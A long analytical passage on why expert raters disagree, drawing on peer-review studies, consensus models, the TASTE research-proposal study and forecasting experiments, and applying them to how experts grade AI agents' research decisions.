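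Evidence from PLOS ONE suggests that differing views of what matters don't fully explain why reviewers disagree. The journal asks reviewers to judge only whether a paper is valid, not its novelty or likely impact. If differing views of what matters were the main source of disagreement, these reviewers should agree more than others do. But *The Social Structure of Consensus in Scientific Review* (2018) reports an intraclass correlation of only 0.19 in the first round of review. It describes this as strikingly similar to the average of 0.17 that Bornmann and colleagues found for journals in general, though 0.17 is their average kappa. Their average for correlations and intraclass correlations was 0.34, so if anything, the PLOS ONE reviewers agreed less than usual.

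The reviewers may have ignored the instructions and judged importance anyway. They may also have had stable disagreements about validity itself, such as how many control experiments are enough. The result counts against the idea that reviewers disagree only because some like novelty more than others, but it doesn't show that the disagreement is passing error.

A small repeated-rating study of agent decisions can be informative, but three experts are too few for a precise answer. Suppose each of them grades 40 decisions twice, for 240 ratings in all, and the true variances are those in the worked example. By a rough calculation, the 95% interval for the preference share would be about 22% to 58%, around the true value of 42%. With ten experts, it would be about 33% to 50%. Both intervals assume that the decisions are unrelated, and they will be wider if the decisions come from only a few logs.

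### Testing for groups of raters

Preferences can also show up without a second rating if several experts share them. If the experts belong to two schools of thought, their ratings will agree closely within each school and much less between schools, a pattern that carelessness wouldn't normally produce.

Anthropologists have a formal test of this kind. Romney, Weller and Batchelder (1986), in *Culture as Consensus*, wanted to find out what a community believes by asking people whose knowledge varies, without having an answer key. They assume that each person knows the community's answer to a question with some probability *D*, called competence, and otherwise guesses. For yes-or-no questions without a tendency towards either answer, it follows that

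agreement beyond chance between A and B = D_A × D_B

If one person's competence is 0.8 and another's is 0.5, their agreement beyond chance is 0.40, so they give the same answer 70% of the time. When everyone draws on the same set of answers, a single number per person explains the agreement between every pair. Researchers check this with factor analysis, which looks for the fewest underlying patterns that reproduce the pairwise figures. By the usual rule of thumb, there is one consensus if the first factor is at least three times as strong as the second and nobody's competence is negative.

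This rule can miss quite large differences in taste. Suppose six experts, three from each of two schools, say whether an agent was right to make each of many decisions. The schools want different things from the agent and have opposite answers for a quarter of the decisions. If each expert knows their own school's answer 80% of the time, the first factor is exactly three times as strong as the second, and the six experts barely pass as a single culture.

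Later versions of the theory drop the assumption of a single answer key. *Cultural consensus theory for multiple consensus truths* (Anders and Batchelder, 2012) presents a model that allows for several groups, each with its own answer key, and estimates each person's group from the data. For experts' judgments of research directions, this could be more useful than a single agreement coefficient because it could show, for example, that one group approves of abandoning failing projects early and another doesn't.

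In *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019) applied a similar idea to the labels people give to text. They collected 50 ratings for each of about 500 pairs of sentences, using a sliding scale for how likely the second sentence was to be true, given the first. If everyone had the same answer in mind and made small errors, the ratings for a pair should form a single bell curve. The researchers compared that curve with a mixture of two or more, testing both on held-out ratings to avoid favoring needless complexity. About a fifth of the pairs had a substantial second peak, so the raters seem to have settled on different answers rather than scattering around one.

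That study depended on having 50 ratings per item. Three experts' grades are too few to show two peaks, and even with 50, a second peak might come from a sentence that half the raters misread. Two peaks on many items also don't show that the same people agree with each other every time. To check that, researchers need to know who gave which rating, as in the anthropologists' method.

The test is simpler when the groups are known in advance. Hönekopp's second experiment used Asian, Black and Caucasian raters and faces, and raters gave faces of their own race slightly higher ratings on average than raters of other races did (3.5 against 3.3). Reviewers can be grouped by discipline in the same way. Jirschitzka and Oeberst (2017), in *Inter-rater reliability and validity of peer reviews in an interdisciplinary field*, analyzed 443 reviews of 145 conference submissions by 130 reviewers. The reviewers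 agreed poorly, but those from a paper's own discipline didn't rate it significantly differently from those outside it. Their disagreement therefore wasn't mainly due to loyalty to their own field. They could still have had other preferences, since people within a discipline can differ as much as people across disciplines.

*Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review* (2026) finds that a paper's research area helps to predict whether it is accepted, even after allowing for the year and the reviewers' scores. Differences in scoring habits between areas explain only part of this. Putting every area's scores on a common scale, with the same average and spread, left 79% of the variation in acceptance rates between areas. But reviewers mostly handle papers from their own area, so the difference may lie in the papers, the reviewers or the area chairs. To separate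 these possibilities, people from different areas would have to rate the same papers.

Group tests cannot distinguish an expert whose taste nobody else in the sample shares from a careless one, because neither agrees with anyone. Telling them apart requires having each expert rate the same items again.

### Where repeated ratings mislead

The most obvious problem is memory. An expert who remembers giving a decision a 2 may give it a 2 again to be consistent. If the experts in the worked example remember a fifth of their ratings and repeat those exactly, the within-rater correlation rises from 0.61 to 0.69, and the preference share of disagreement appears to be 53% instead of 42%. An expert who has spent an hour on an agent's log may well remember the rating they gave, whereas faces in a large set are easy to confuse.

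A longer delay helps, as does mixing the old decisions with new ones. But over six months, an expert may read a new paper or see a similar experiment succeed, and change their mind about what the agent should have done. The method would count this as passing error, even though both ratings were consistent with what the expert knew at the time. A few weeks is probably a sensible compromise. Experts should also record anything relevant they learn in between.

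The second reading may be better than the first. Someone who already knows how the project turned out can follow the log more easily and may catch a detail they had missed. The resulting change in the rating is a correction that a third reading might not reverse, although it will look like passing error.

An average measure of consistency can hide differences between experts. Williams, Martin and Rast (2021) point out in *Putting the individual into reliability* that the usual reliability coefficients assume everyone is equally consistent. If one of three experts repeats nearly every grade and another changes half of them, the average describes neither. Researchers should publish the within-rater correlation for each expert.

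The most serious limitation is that a persistent mistake, such as always reading loss as accuracy, looks like a preference. AI graders illustrate this well because they can rate a paper repeatedly without remembering their earlier ratings. In *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026), the language model GPT-4o-mini scored 232 papers five times each from their abstracts. Averaging two runs instead of using one raised the correlation with the human benchmark from 0.40 to 0.46. But the model was consistently too generous, giving nearly all the papers at least a 6, the fixed cutoff for acceptance. Averaging more runs could not correct this, and kappa at that cutoff stayed at about 0.05.

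A third step can separate persistent mistakes from preferences. After the second rating, researchers give each expert a checked list of the relevant facts, such as the size of the test and what the columns mean, and ask for a final rating. If the rating changes for a reason the expert can state, the earlier difference was at least partly correctable error. If it stays the same, it is more likely to reflect what the expert expects or values. But people can be stubborn, and reading the other side's case may not change their minds. When Beygelzimer and colleagues showed area chairs the other committee's reviews of papers on which the two committees had disagreed, the chairs conceded in only 7% of their answers that the other committee had made the right decision.

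## What experts give as their reasons when they disagree

Having experts rate the same work twice shows whether a disagreement lasts, but finding out what it is about requires asking them. While building TASTE, their August 2026 test of whether AI models can judge research proposals, Baig and colleagues recorded AI safety researchers explaining to each other why they had scored the same proposals differently.

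In over a third of the disagreements, the main reason was a mistake, a gap in someone's knowledge or an unclear text. Most of the others came from different expectations about experiments nobody had run, or from different views of what makes research worth doing. The disagreements were about proposals, so applying the results to an agent's decisions is again an inference.

### Ten researchers and 135 proposals

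A language model wrote three proposals of about 280 words each for each of 45 research questions. Four of a group of ten researchers, who had between six months and four years of experience in AI safety, scored each proposal. A score of 1 meant a typical language model's idea, and a 5 meant an idea worthy of an experienced full-time researcher. For each question, the researchers also rated their confidence as weak, medium or strong.

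The four researchers first worked alone, with 90 minutes for every 15 proposals, or six minutes per proposal. They then split into two pairs, and each pair spent an hour discussing its disagreements about those 15 proposals. Afterwards, each researcher could revise their scores, but the pairs didn't have to reach a consensus. Since neither pair had talked to the other, Baig and colleagues could use each pair to check the other's judgments.

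The instructions were meant to prevent some disagreements. For example, researchers were told to ignore how well a proposal answered its question, and not to mark it down for easily fixed details such as the choice of model.

### The reasons in 129 disagreements

The discussions yielded 129 disagreements, each with one main reason:

| Main reason | Share | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Different expectations, e.g. about how well a technique would generalize | 23% | Factual bet |
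| Different weights on importance, tractability and novelty | 21% | Values |
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% | Correctable error |
| One researcher didn't know about relevant earlier work | 9% | Correctable error |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% | Ambiguity |
| Unclear how well the proposal answered its question | 5% | Ambiguity |
| Other | About 19% | Unknown |

Correctable error and ambiguity together account for 37% of the disagreements. Ambiguity differs from error because nobody is mistaken when a text allows two readings, but a clearer text would remove the disagreement. Factual bets, which experiments could settle at least in principle, account for 23%, and values for 21%. With only 129 disagreements, each figure has a margin of error of 7 or 8 percentage points, so it's unclear from this study whether bets or values are more common.

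A language model, Fable 5, summarized the transcripts, drew up categories from its own summaries, and assigned each disagreement to one of them. Baig and colleagues reviewed the AI-assisted work but do not report how often a person would have chosen the same category.

Many disagreements probably don't have a single main reason. In one that Baig and colleagues describe, a researcher liked a proposal because it was a simple first step, while the partner thought it lacked novelty and preferred another. That sounds like a difference in values, but it could partly be a difference in knowledge, because the partner also cited existing research and the first researcher hadn't seen any relevant papers. After they talked, the first researcher gave both proposals a 3 but still slightly preferred the simple one, and the partner still preferred the other.

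A more basic problem is that the reasons people give aren't always what caused their scores. People are unlikely to say "I was tired" or "I score everything low" in a discussion. Neither leniency nor passing error appears among the named reasons, though both must have caused some of the disagreements. Someone who wavered between a 3 and a 4 and happened to choose the 3 may well think of a respectable argument for it when a partner asks. The shares for bets and values could therefore overstate how much disagreement comes from stable preferences.

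The share of disagreements caused by misreadings depends on the material and the time available. Researchers given half an hour per proposal instead of six minutes would presumably misread fewer of them. But agent logs are far longer than 280 words and aren't written to be easy to follow, so misreadings may well cause more than 17% of the disagreements about agents' decisions.

### Agreement with people outside the pair

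If errors and ambiguity cause over a third of the disagreements, discussion should help. Two researchers who correct their misreadings should agree more with each other and with anyone else who read the proposals properly. Baig and colleagues tested this by checking how often the members of the other pair shared a researcher's preference between two proposals.

Chance agreement is 50% here, so kappa is twice the agreement minus 1:

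| Preferences | Agreement with outsiders | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| All, before discussion | 53% | 0.06 |
| All, after discussion | 49% | −0.02 |
| Strong confidence, before discussion | 59% | 0.18 |
| Strong confidence, after discussion | 68% | 0.36 |
| Final 92 pairs | 77% | 0.54 |

These figures leave out ties, which tends to make agreement look higher. Even so, the researchers' agreement with outsiders was only 53% before the discussion and 49% afterwards, a drop small enough to be due to chance.

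Agreement rose only for the strong-confidence preferences. For the others, it fell from about 52% to 44%. Discussion may therefore have helped the researchers tell which of their opinions others would share, without making their opinions better on average. This is plausible because someone who is still sure after hearing the objections probably has a better case than someone who has never heard them.

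But the evidence for any improvement is weak. The 68% comes from 58 comparisons, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 56% to 80% even if the comparisons are independent. One researcher supplied 30 of the 58.

Baig and colleagues argue that discussion adds information that wasn't in the solo scores. When they averaged a confident researcher's solo score with the partner's, agreement with outsiders was 57%, compared with 68% after a discussion. The test is sensible, but the 57% comes from only 44 comparisons, and an 11-point gap between such small samples could easily be luck.

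### What filtering discards

Baig and colleagues got from 68% to 77% by keeping only the pairs of proposals that a confident researcher had scored at least two points apart, adding pairs that answered different questions, and limiting each proposal to ten pairs.

After the discussions, the researchers had 353 preferences between proposals that answered the same question. Requiring strong confidence left 65, and also requiring a gap of at least two points left 19. The final test contains 18 of these, and its other 74 pairs compare proposals on different questions.

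The 77% also depends on how it is calculated. Often no single outsider had scored both proposals in a pair, so Baig and colleagues took a score for each proposal from a randomly chosen outsider and counted the higher-scoring proposal as preferred. This can reverse the result if one outsider is harsher than the other. In their summary of the study, they report that a stricter measure, using only outsiders who scored both proposals, gives 83% (a kappa of 0.66), but it covers only 50 of the 92 pairs. But four proposals appear in ten pairs each, and without them agreement falls to about 70% (a kappa of 0.40).

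Two researchers gave 65 of the 92 preferences that serve as correct answers, and four of the ten researchers gave none. So the 77% mostly measures how often other researchers share the confident opinions of two people.

High agreement on clear cases is weak evidence of agreement on contested ones, because selecting clear cases raises agreement even if nobody's judgment improves. Suppose two experts each judge how much better one proposal is than another, and their judgments are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.3. They will prefer the same proposal in about 60% of random pairs. If we keep only the 5% of pairs where the first expert sees the biggest difference, the second expert will agree on about 77% of them. On the remaining pairs, they will agree only about 59% of the time.

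Selection of this kind can't fully explain the agreement in TASTE, because a wide gap in ratings didn't produce agreement on its own. Before discussion, researchers' preferences between proposals on the same question matched those of outsiders only 46% to 53% of the time at every level of confidence, even with a gap of two points or more. Confidence after discussion does seem to carry some information. However, Baig and colleagues justified their filters with the same ratings they used to estimate agreement, so new ratings might agree somewhat less.

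The discarded pairs most resemble a choice between two sensible next steps. When a confident researcher saw a gap of only one point between proposals on the same question, outsiders agreed about 61% of the time, and when the researcher was less confident, agreement was no better than chance. Doing well on the final 92 pairs would show that an AI model can spot large differences in quality as confident researchers see them. The model could still be useless for close calls, where the researchers have no common answer for it to match.

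### Agreement within panels and between them

In the mock NIH panels that Carnes and Pier describe, discussion greatly raised agreement among reviewers on the same panel but did not raise agreement between panels.

Reviewers on a panel can agree among themselves what their scores mean. Pier, Raclaw and colleagues (2017), in *Your comments are meaner than your score*, studied "score calibration talk", in which reviewers discuss whether a score fits the accompanying comments. If a panel decides that a proposal with two serious weaknesses can't get better than a 4, its scores will be more consistent, but another panel may settle on a 3.

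Fogelholm and colleagues (2012) found that panel discussion does not improve the reliability of peer review for medical research grant proposals. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, a study of European Union research grants, reports that in earlier work on panels, discussion reduced disagreement among individual raters but did not make the final score more reliable. In the EU program, raters already agreed closely before they met, so there was little disagreement for discussion to reduce.

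Panel discussion also changes relatively few funding decisions. *Grant reviewer perceptions of the quality, effectiveness, and influence of panel discussion* reports that reviewers' scores generally move closer together, but some studies estimate that only 10% to 13% of proposals cross the funding line as a result.

Labs that have experts discuss an agent's decisions should therefore keep a second pair of experts out of the discussion, as Baig and colleagues did.

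### What NeurIPS chairs said about split decisions

The organizers of the 2021 NeurIPS experiment also surveyed chairs about their reasons when the two committees disagreed on a paper. Beygelzimer and colleagues report that the chair called the paper borderline and saw no real disagreement in 48% of answers, and stood by their own committee's decision in 45%. The chair conceded that the other committee was right in only 7%.

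Errors may have caused more than 7% of the splits, because when one committee misses a serious flaw that the other finds, the first chair should concede but the second should stand by the decision. If every error produced one answer of each kind, errors would account for about 14% of the answers. This figure is rough because chairs may refuse to admit mistakes and because both committees responded for only 18 papers. Beygelzimer and colleagues received feedback on 99 of the 203 split papers, and they suspect that the chairs who answered were more diligent than the rest.

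The chairs' comments described much the same kinds of disagreement as the TASTE discussions did. Some committees disagreed about how valuable a contribution was or how much its limitations mattered. In other cases, one committee found an incorrect proof, a flawed method or very similar earlier work that the other missed.

The conference's decisions on split papers also provide some evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's willingness to concede. It accepted these papers unless they had a "fatal flaw", meaning something like an error in a major result that the authors couldn't easily fix. It rejected only four of the 203 papers on these grounds, and in two more cases the committees disagreed about whether a flaw was fatal. Fatal flaws that one committee overlooked therefore seem to explain only a few percent of the splits. This count doesn't include smaller oversights, or misreadings that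 led a committee to reject a good paper, and either could explain many more.

The TASTE list has no equivalent of the large "borderline" group. The researchers in TASTE could call two proposals equal, but a conference has to accept or reject every paper, so a slightly more generous mood can produce a split. Experts who grade agents' decisions as pass or fail will probably split often for the same reason. Asking them for reasons won't reveal much, because they may not really disagree.

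### Co-authors who know the papers well

*How do Authors' Perceptions of their Papers Compare with Co-authors' Perceptions* (Rastogi, Stelmakh and colleagues, 2022) describes the 2021 survey in which NeurIPS authors ranked their own submissions by scientific contribution. The researchers told authors not to discuss their answers and promised that co-authors would never see them. Co-authors disagreed about the order of 32% of the pairs of joint papers that neither of them had ranked as tied.

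Their 68% agreement gives a kappa of 0.36, the same as for confident researchers in TASTE after discussion. The match is a coincidence, since the two studies used very different material. But their result suggests that knowing every detail of the work doesn't bring experts close to full agreement.

Rastogi and colleagues question whether papers have a "true quality" at all. If they did, authors should know it better than anyone, at least when comparing their own papers. A Communications of the ACM summary of the survey suggests that judging papers may have "no objective right answer".

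That may be true, but the survey doesn't establish it. Co-authors can be biased in different directions, since each has reason to favor the paper they worked on most. The papers of one research group may also be close in quality. And two co-authors can agree on every fact in both papers but still make different bets about which will matter more, because that depends on what other researchers do with them. The survey makes misreading an unlikely cause of disagreement, but co-authors could still disagree because of different bets or different values.

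Authors also seem to overestimate how widely others share their judgment. When they ranked two of their papers and gave them different chances of acceptance, 93% of the time they gave the higher chance to the paper they thought was better. But when the conference accepted only one of the two, 34% of the time it was the one the author had ranked lower. An expert who is sure that any competent colleague would agree about an agent's decision may be making the same mistake.

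Reading the reviews changed many authors' minds. In about half of the answers to a later question, authors reported a different view of their paper's contribution, and even for rejected papers, they reported a more positive view in over 30% of answers. Authors look much more open to persuasion than the chairs, but an author could report a slight change, while a chair had to say that the committee had made the wrong decision. Authors also answered the later question in only 12% of possible cases.

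### Rechecking the reasons

A drawback of discussion is that people may give way to each other. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) had people examine each other's reasons without meeting. Four annotators labeled 500 pairs of sentences by whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. They could choose more than one label, and they wrote a one-sentence reason for each.

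At least a month later, each annotator saw all the reasons for every pair, including their own, without names. They then judged whether each reason made sense for its label. Weber-Genzel and colleagues counted a label as an error if none of the people who had chosen it still accepted their own reason. If at least one did, they treated the label as legitimate, even if it contradicted other labels.

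The annotators stood by 88.6% of their 1,933 reasons, but 188 of the 500 pairs had at least one label that counted as an error. Removing the reasons that annotators no longer stood by raised Krippendorff's alpha from 0.35 to 0.50. Keeping only the reasons that most of the other annotators accepted raised it to 0.69, but that increase is partly automatic, because it removes the labels that other people dislike. When only the reasons that annotators stood by were counted, pairs still had 1.5 different labels on average, down from 1.76, so much of the variation was not error by the annotators' own standards.

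But people don't catch all their own mistakes. Of the reasons given for the "neither" label, 153 failed at least one of the two checks. The annotators who wrote them still accepted 92 of these, and only the other annotators rejected them. The opposite happened when one annotator saw a contradiction between a price "as low as 5 or 6 cents" and a claim that the price could be as much as $5. That annotator later rejected this reasoning, although two of the other three accepted it. It makes sense to record both checks and look more closely where they conflict.

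Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed these judgments in *From Ground Truth to Measurement* and concluded that the annotators' disagreements looked more like stable individual differences than scatter around a single right answer. The largest source of variance in their model was how strictly each annotator judged (1.16), followed by the sentence pairs (0.94). Whether a particular judge tended to accept a particular author's reasons contributed 0.23.

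But a difference in strictness is a difference in leniency, and doesn't show that people read the sentences differently. The 0.23 is closer to a measure of shared outlook, but it includes annotators judging their own reasons, so some of it may be people agreeing with themselves. Chew and colleagues warn that such patterns don't prove that several views are legitimate, since two people may agree only because they use the same bad shortcut or had the same training.

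### The same method for an agent's decision

The method could work for the two experts who gave a 2 and a 4 to the agent that dropped its ambitious idea after one small test. Each would write down the reasons for the score. A month later, they would see all the reasons without names, next to the relevant part of the log, and judge each one. The results might look like this:

| Reason | Its author, a month later | The other expert | Kind |
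|---|---|---|---|
| The test was large enough to rely on (score of 4) | Rejects it after noticing that there were only twenty examples | Rejects it | Correctable error |
| A bigger test would probably have found the effect (score of 2) | Still accepts it | Finds it reasonable but expects the opposite | Factual bet |
| With most of the week left, the long shot was worth the risk (score of 2) | Still accepts it | Understands it but would rather have a safe result | Values |

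The original method can identify the first kind of reason but can't tell the other two apart, because in both cases the author stands by the reason and the other expert finds it sensible.

Further questions could separate them. Each expert could estimate the chance that a bigger test would have found the effect, and say what score the decision would deserve if they knew that it would, and if they knew that it wouldn't. Suppose both experts would give the decision a 1 in the first case and a 5 in the second. If one thinks the chance is 75% and the other thinks it is 25%, their average scores come to exactly 2 and 4:

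0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 5 = 2

0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 5 = 4

The whole gap then comes from different predictions about the test, and the experts would agree if they knew how it would have turned out. But if both give each result a 50% chance, and one would score the decision 1 or 3 depending on the result while the other would score it 3 or 5, they would disagree whatever the result. That gap could come from different values, which may be worth keeping in the ratings, or from one expert being a harsher rater. To tell which, researchers would need to see how the same two experts score other decisions.

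Rechecking also takes time. The VariErr annotators each spent about 26 hours on the first round and 15 on the second, or roughly three and then two minutes per pair of sentences. Experts who return to an agent log after a month may have to reread much of it. A lab could save time by rechecking only the decisions where its experts' scores are far apart, but it would then miss any decision where both experts made the same mistake.

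## Whether later results bear the experts out

Some research disagreements are about what the results will be, like the 23% of disagreements in TASTE that came down to different expectations. Once the results exist, researchers can check who was right. If differences in taste are differences in skill, some experts should consistently predict results better than others. If none do, skill can't explain why the experts differ.

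There is little evidence so far. In most studies, experts as a group predicted later results weakly or no better than chance. No study of machine learning seems to have collected enough predictions from each expert to show whether some predict better than others.

### Citations seven years later

Seven years after NeurIPS 2014, Cortes and Lawrence looked up the citation counts of its submissions. They had counts for the 414 accepted papers and traced 680 of the 1,264 rejected ones. They compared the reviewers' average scores with the logarithm of the citation count, so that a few famous papers wouldn't dominate the result.

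| Reviewers' score | Papers | Correlation with citations | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | Accepted | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Quality | Rejected | 0.22 | 0.04 |
| Potential for major impact | Accepted | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Confidence in the review | Accepted | 0.25 | 0.05 |

The quality score was the main basis for accepting papers, but it was almost useless for predicting which accepted papers would get the most citations. The separate impact score did slightly better. Reviewers' confidence in their own reviews was the best predictor. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that clear writing makes reviewers more confident and also attracts citations. Confidence seems to depend partly on the paper, since the two committees' confidence in the same paper had a correlation of 0.39.

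They conclude that reviewers were better at recognizing weak papers than strong ones. That may be true, but some of the gap between the correlations of 0.22 for rejected papers and 0.05 for accepted ones comes from selection. Accepted papers, like the NIH applications that had all won funding, cover a narrower range of scores. If quality scores and citations had a correlation of 0.30 across all submissions, and the conference simply accepted the top quarter by score, the correlation would be about 0.22 among rejected papers, as observed, and about 0.15 among accepted ones. The actual 0.05 is two standard errors below 0.15, which is only moderate evidence that reviewers are worse at judging strong papers.

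Selection can also lower the correlation because a paper with mediocre scores usually gets in only if the chairs see some other merit in it, and that merit may earn it citations later. Accepted papers with low scores would then be cited more than expected from their scores, even if the reviewers had scored them sensibly.

The result seems to hold beyond 2014. *Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Artificially Generated Scientific Research* (2025) reports a weak positive correlation between review scores and citations for accepted papers at most venues, and a negligible one at NeurIPS.

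Citations are a weak measure of a paper's worth. Cortes and Lawrence point out that they miss its use in industry and public policy. Acceptance at a prominent conference probably attracts citations by itself, and authors often improve a rejected paper before publishing it elsewhere. One rejected paper ended up with more citations than all but two of the accepted ones. *Is Peer-Reviewing Worth the Effort?* (Church, Chandrasekar and colleagues, 2024) found that a paper's early citations predict its later citations better than its venue does. This could mean that readers judge papers better than reviewers do, or just that people cite what others already cite. A reviewer who cares more about rigor than popularity also hasn't made an error by favoring a rigorous paper that later gets few citations.

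Average scores also can't show whether some reviewers are better judges than others. The *Journal of High Energy Physics* allows a more direct test, because over 2,000 of its reviewers each handled at least five papers. *Anomalies in the peer-review system* (2016) reports that, compared with other reviewers, those with unusual records accepted papers that got fewer citations and rejected papers that got more. According to *Influence of Reviewer Interaction Network on Long-term Citations* (2017), earlier work had found that reviewers who accept or reject nearly everything are poor judges of quality.

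But differences in leniency could produce the same pattern. Someone who accepts everything will accept weak papers, and someone who rejects everything will reject strong ones, even if both could rank the papers perfectly.

### Predicting which of two ideas works better

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, tested predictions against experimental results instead of citations. They took pairs of competing ideas from published papers, such as two ways to get a language model to ignore its safety training, and asked 25 researchers which idea had done better on most of the paper's benchmarks. The researchers, five for each of five topics, judged 45 pairs in all and spent about nine minutes on each pair.

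The majority vote of the five experts picked the better idea 48.9% of the time, about as often as a coin flip would. Wen and colleagues also built a system that combines a language model trained on the results of earlier papers with a tool for searching the literature. It picked the better idea 64.4% of the time. With only 45 pairs, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, at roughly 35% to 63% for the experts and 50% to 77% for the system. The two scores differ by seven pairs, which could be luck. But even at 63%, the experts would be wrong on more than a third of the pairs.

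The system scored 77% on the full set of 1,585 pairs, so the results were at least partly predictable. It may have partly learned what winning ideas look like in published papers, though Wen and colleagues found little sign that it relied on superficial features such as how recent an idea was. It scored 63.6% on 33 comparisons from unpublished projects, but that sample is too small to rule out a true accuracy no better than chance.

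Wen and colleagues also report that individual experts agreed with the majority 75.1% of the time, which they call similar to the 75.8% agreement on paper decisions at NeurIPS 2021. The two figures aren't comparable, because each expert's own vote helps to make the majority. Wen and colleagues don't give a chance level for their measure, but it is easy to calculate. Five people who flip coins will split 3–2 in 20 of the 32 possible outcomes, 4–1 in 10 and 5–0 in 2, so their average agreement with the majority is

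(20 × 3 + 10 × 4 + 2 × 5) / (32 × 5) = 110 / 160, or about 69%

The experts' 75.1% is only slightly higher. By the same kind of calculation, two of these experts would have agreed on 55% to 63% of the pairs, compared with 50% by chance. Their agreement beyond chance would be 0.10 to 0.25, compared with about 0.35 for the NeurIPS committees.

The study comes close to testing whether some experts are more skilled than others. Wen and colleagues picked the most accurate expert on each of the five topics, and together these experts got 27 of the 45 pairs (60.0%) right. But they were chosen using the same pairs, so they would look good even without any skill. If all the experts had flipped coins, the most accurate one on each topic would together have got about 31 pairs right. The 60.0% is therefore no evidence that any of the experts had more skill than the others.

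Each expert judged only about nine pairs, far too few to detect a difference in skill. To have an 80% chance of telling an expert who is right 60% of the time from one who is right 50% of the time, researchers would need about 380 pairs from each, assuming the two experts' mistakes are unrelated. At nine minutes per pair, that would take each expert almost 60 hours.

People did much better in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026). They received packets of evidence and correctly answered 73.0% of yes-or-no questions about advances in AI, compared with 52.5% for GPT-4o, an older language model. The events had already happened, and some participants may have partly remembered the answers, although they had to skip any events they recognized. It may also be easier to predict whether the field will reach a milestone than which of two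 similar methods will perform better.

### What happened when people carried out the ideas

In the study by Si, Yang and Hashimoto, experts rated a language model's research ideas as more novel than human researchers' ideas. In *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) then had 43 researchers carry out one idea each. Of these ideas, 19 came from humans and 24 from the model. The researchers were randomly assigned ideas within their preferred topics. They spent an average of 103 hours each on the work and wrote short papers about it. Four or five new reviewers scored each paper without knowing where the idea came from.

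| Average score (1 to 10) | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The AI ideas' scores fell by between one and two points on every measure, significantly more than the human ideas' scores did. The human ideas ended up scoring higher on all four measures, but with so few projects, that difference could be due to chance.

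Reviewers of the proposals often assumed that the methods would work. One expected an AI idea to lead to a solid paper "assuming the experiments are successful and thorough", but admitted that the outcome was hard to predict. Reviewers of the finished papers could see whether the method had outperformed competing methods. They also noticed missing comparisons and heavy computing requirements, which the earlier reviewers had almost entirely overlooked.

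The researchers may have put less effort into the AI ideas. They spent an average of 94 hours on each, compared with 113 on each human idea. But reviewers rated the code equally good for both and considered both about equally faithful to the original plans. Six AI ideas had called for people to judge the results, but the researchers used automatic scoring instead to save time and money. Leaving those six out didn't change the conclusion.

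So the first group of reviewers shared an error: they expected the AI ideas to turn out better than they did. No agreement statistic could have revealed this, because the score model does not separate an error that reviewers share from the quality of the idea.

The study also gives some idea of whether reviewers could tell which ideas *within* each group would turn out well. The correlation between overall scores before and after was −0.09 for the AI ideas and 0.16 for the human ones. The combined correlation is about 0.02, with a 95% interval from −0.30 to 0.33. If a single review has a reliability of 0.3, and each idea had three reviews before and four after, even perfect foresight would give a correlation of only about 0.6. The reviewers may have had a little foresight, but probably not much. All the ideas were new ways of prompting language models, so reviewers might do better or worse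 with other kinds of research.

### Two measures that don't need raters to agree

Two studies from October 2026 measure research taste without relying on a consensus among human raters.

For TasteVal, Jaffe and Sherburn define taste as the ability to get a good result from little computing. A person or a model picks experiments for a fixed problem, and a separate coding agent, the same for everyone, carries them out on one graphics processor for up to 40 hours. They then calculate

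compute multiplier = (computing the best expert attempt needed to reach a score) / (computing this researcher needed to reach it)

A model's multiplier is the time an expert needed to reach a certain score divided by the time the model needed. That score is the final score of whichever did worse. If the expert needed 40 hours to reach it and the model needed 20, the multiplier is 2. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts for eight problems, with at least two experts per problem, and used the best attempt at each problem as the standard. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), while GPT-4, from 2023, had 0.03.

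The experts' own results varied a lot. Luck could explain some of this, since so few people worked on each problem, but Jaffe and Sherburn also describe a difference in method. The strongest experts first measured how much a score changes when the same experiment runs twice, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that. An expert who skips this step and builds on a chance improvement has made a mistake, so at least some differences between researchers' choices are differences in skill.

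A single result can make a sound prediction look wrong. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments, and repeated 24 experiments nine times each to see how much scores vary by chance. They estimate that someone who knew the true average result of every experiment would still have more than a third as much error as someone who always guessed the best score so far. The agent that dropped its idea after one small test may have been reacting to chance variation.

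TasteVal depends on a fixed problem with a known scoring method. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method for four of the problems, two models' multipliers fell by about half, although with four problems this could be chance.

In rTaste, by contrast, the agents chose their own questions. Kanke gave six models seven recent papers on language models and had each model work on every paper twice, once as a single researcher and once as a team. Each time, the model proposed five small experiments and ranked them by how worthwhile they were. For each one, it registered a threshold for the result and the probability that the result would pass it. Another agent then attempted all 415 experiments.

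The forecasts were somewhat informative. Kanke scored them with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for a pass, 0 for a miss), so lower is better. The agents scored 0.192, while always forecasting the pass rate from the other papers would have scored 0.240. A fresh copy of the same model, given only the paper and the five plans, did about as well as the agent that had designed the experiments. Averaging the forecasts of all six models gave 0.179, slightly better than the agents' own score, as expected if some of the differences between forecasts are error.

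The evidence that the agents ranked experiments well is weaker. Three auditor models ranked the finished experiments by research value. The agent's first choice came top in 38% of cases, compared with 20% for a random pick. But the experiment the agent had written down first came top almost as often, and it tended to be an obvious follow-up to the paper. First choices also passed their thresholds more often than last choices (47% against 29%), so the agents seem to have favored experiments that were likely to succeed.

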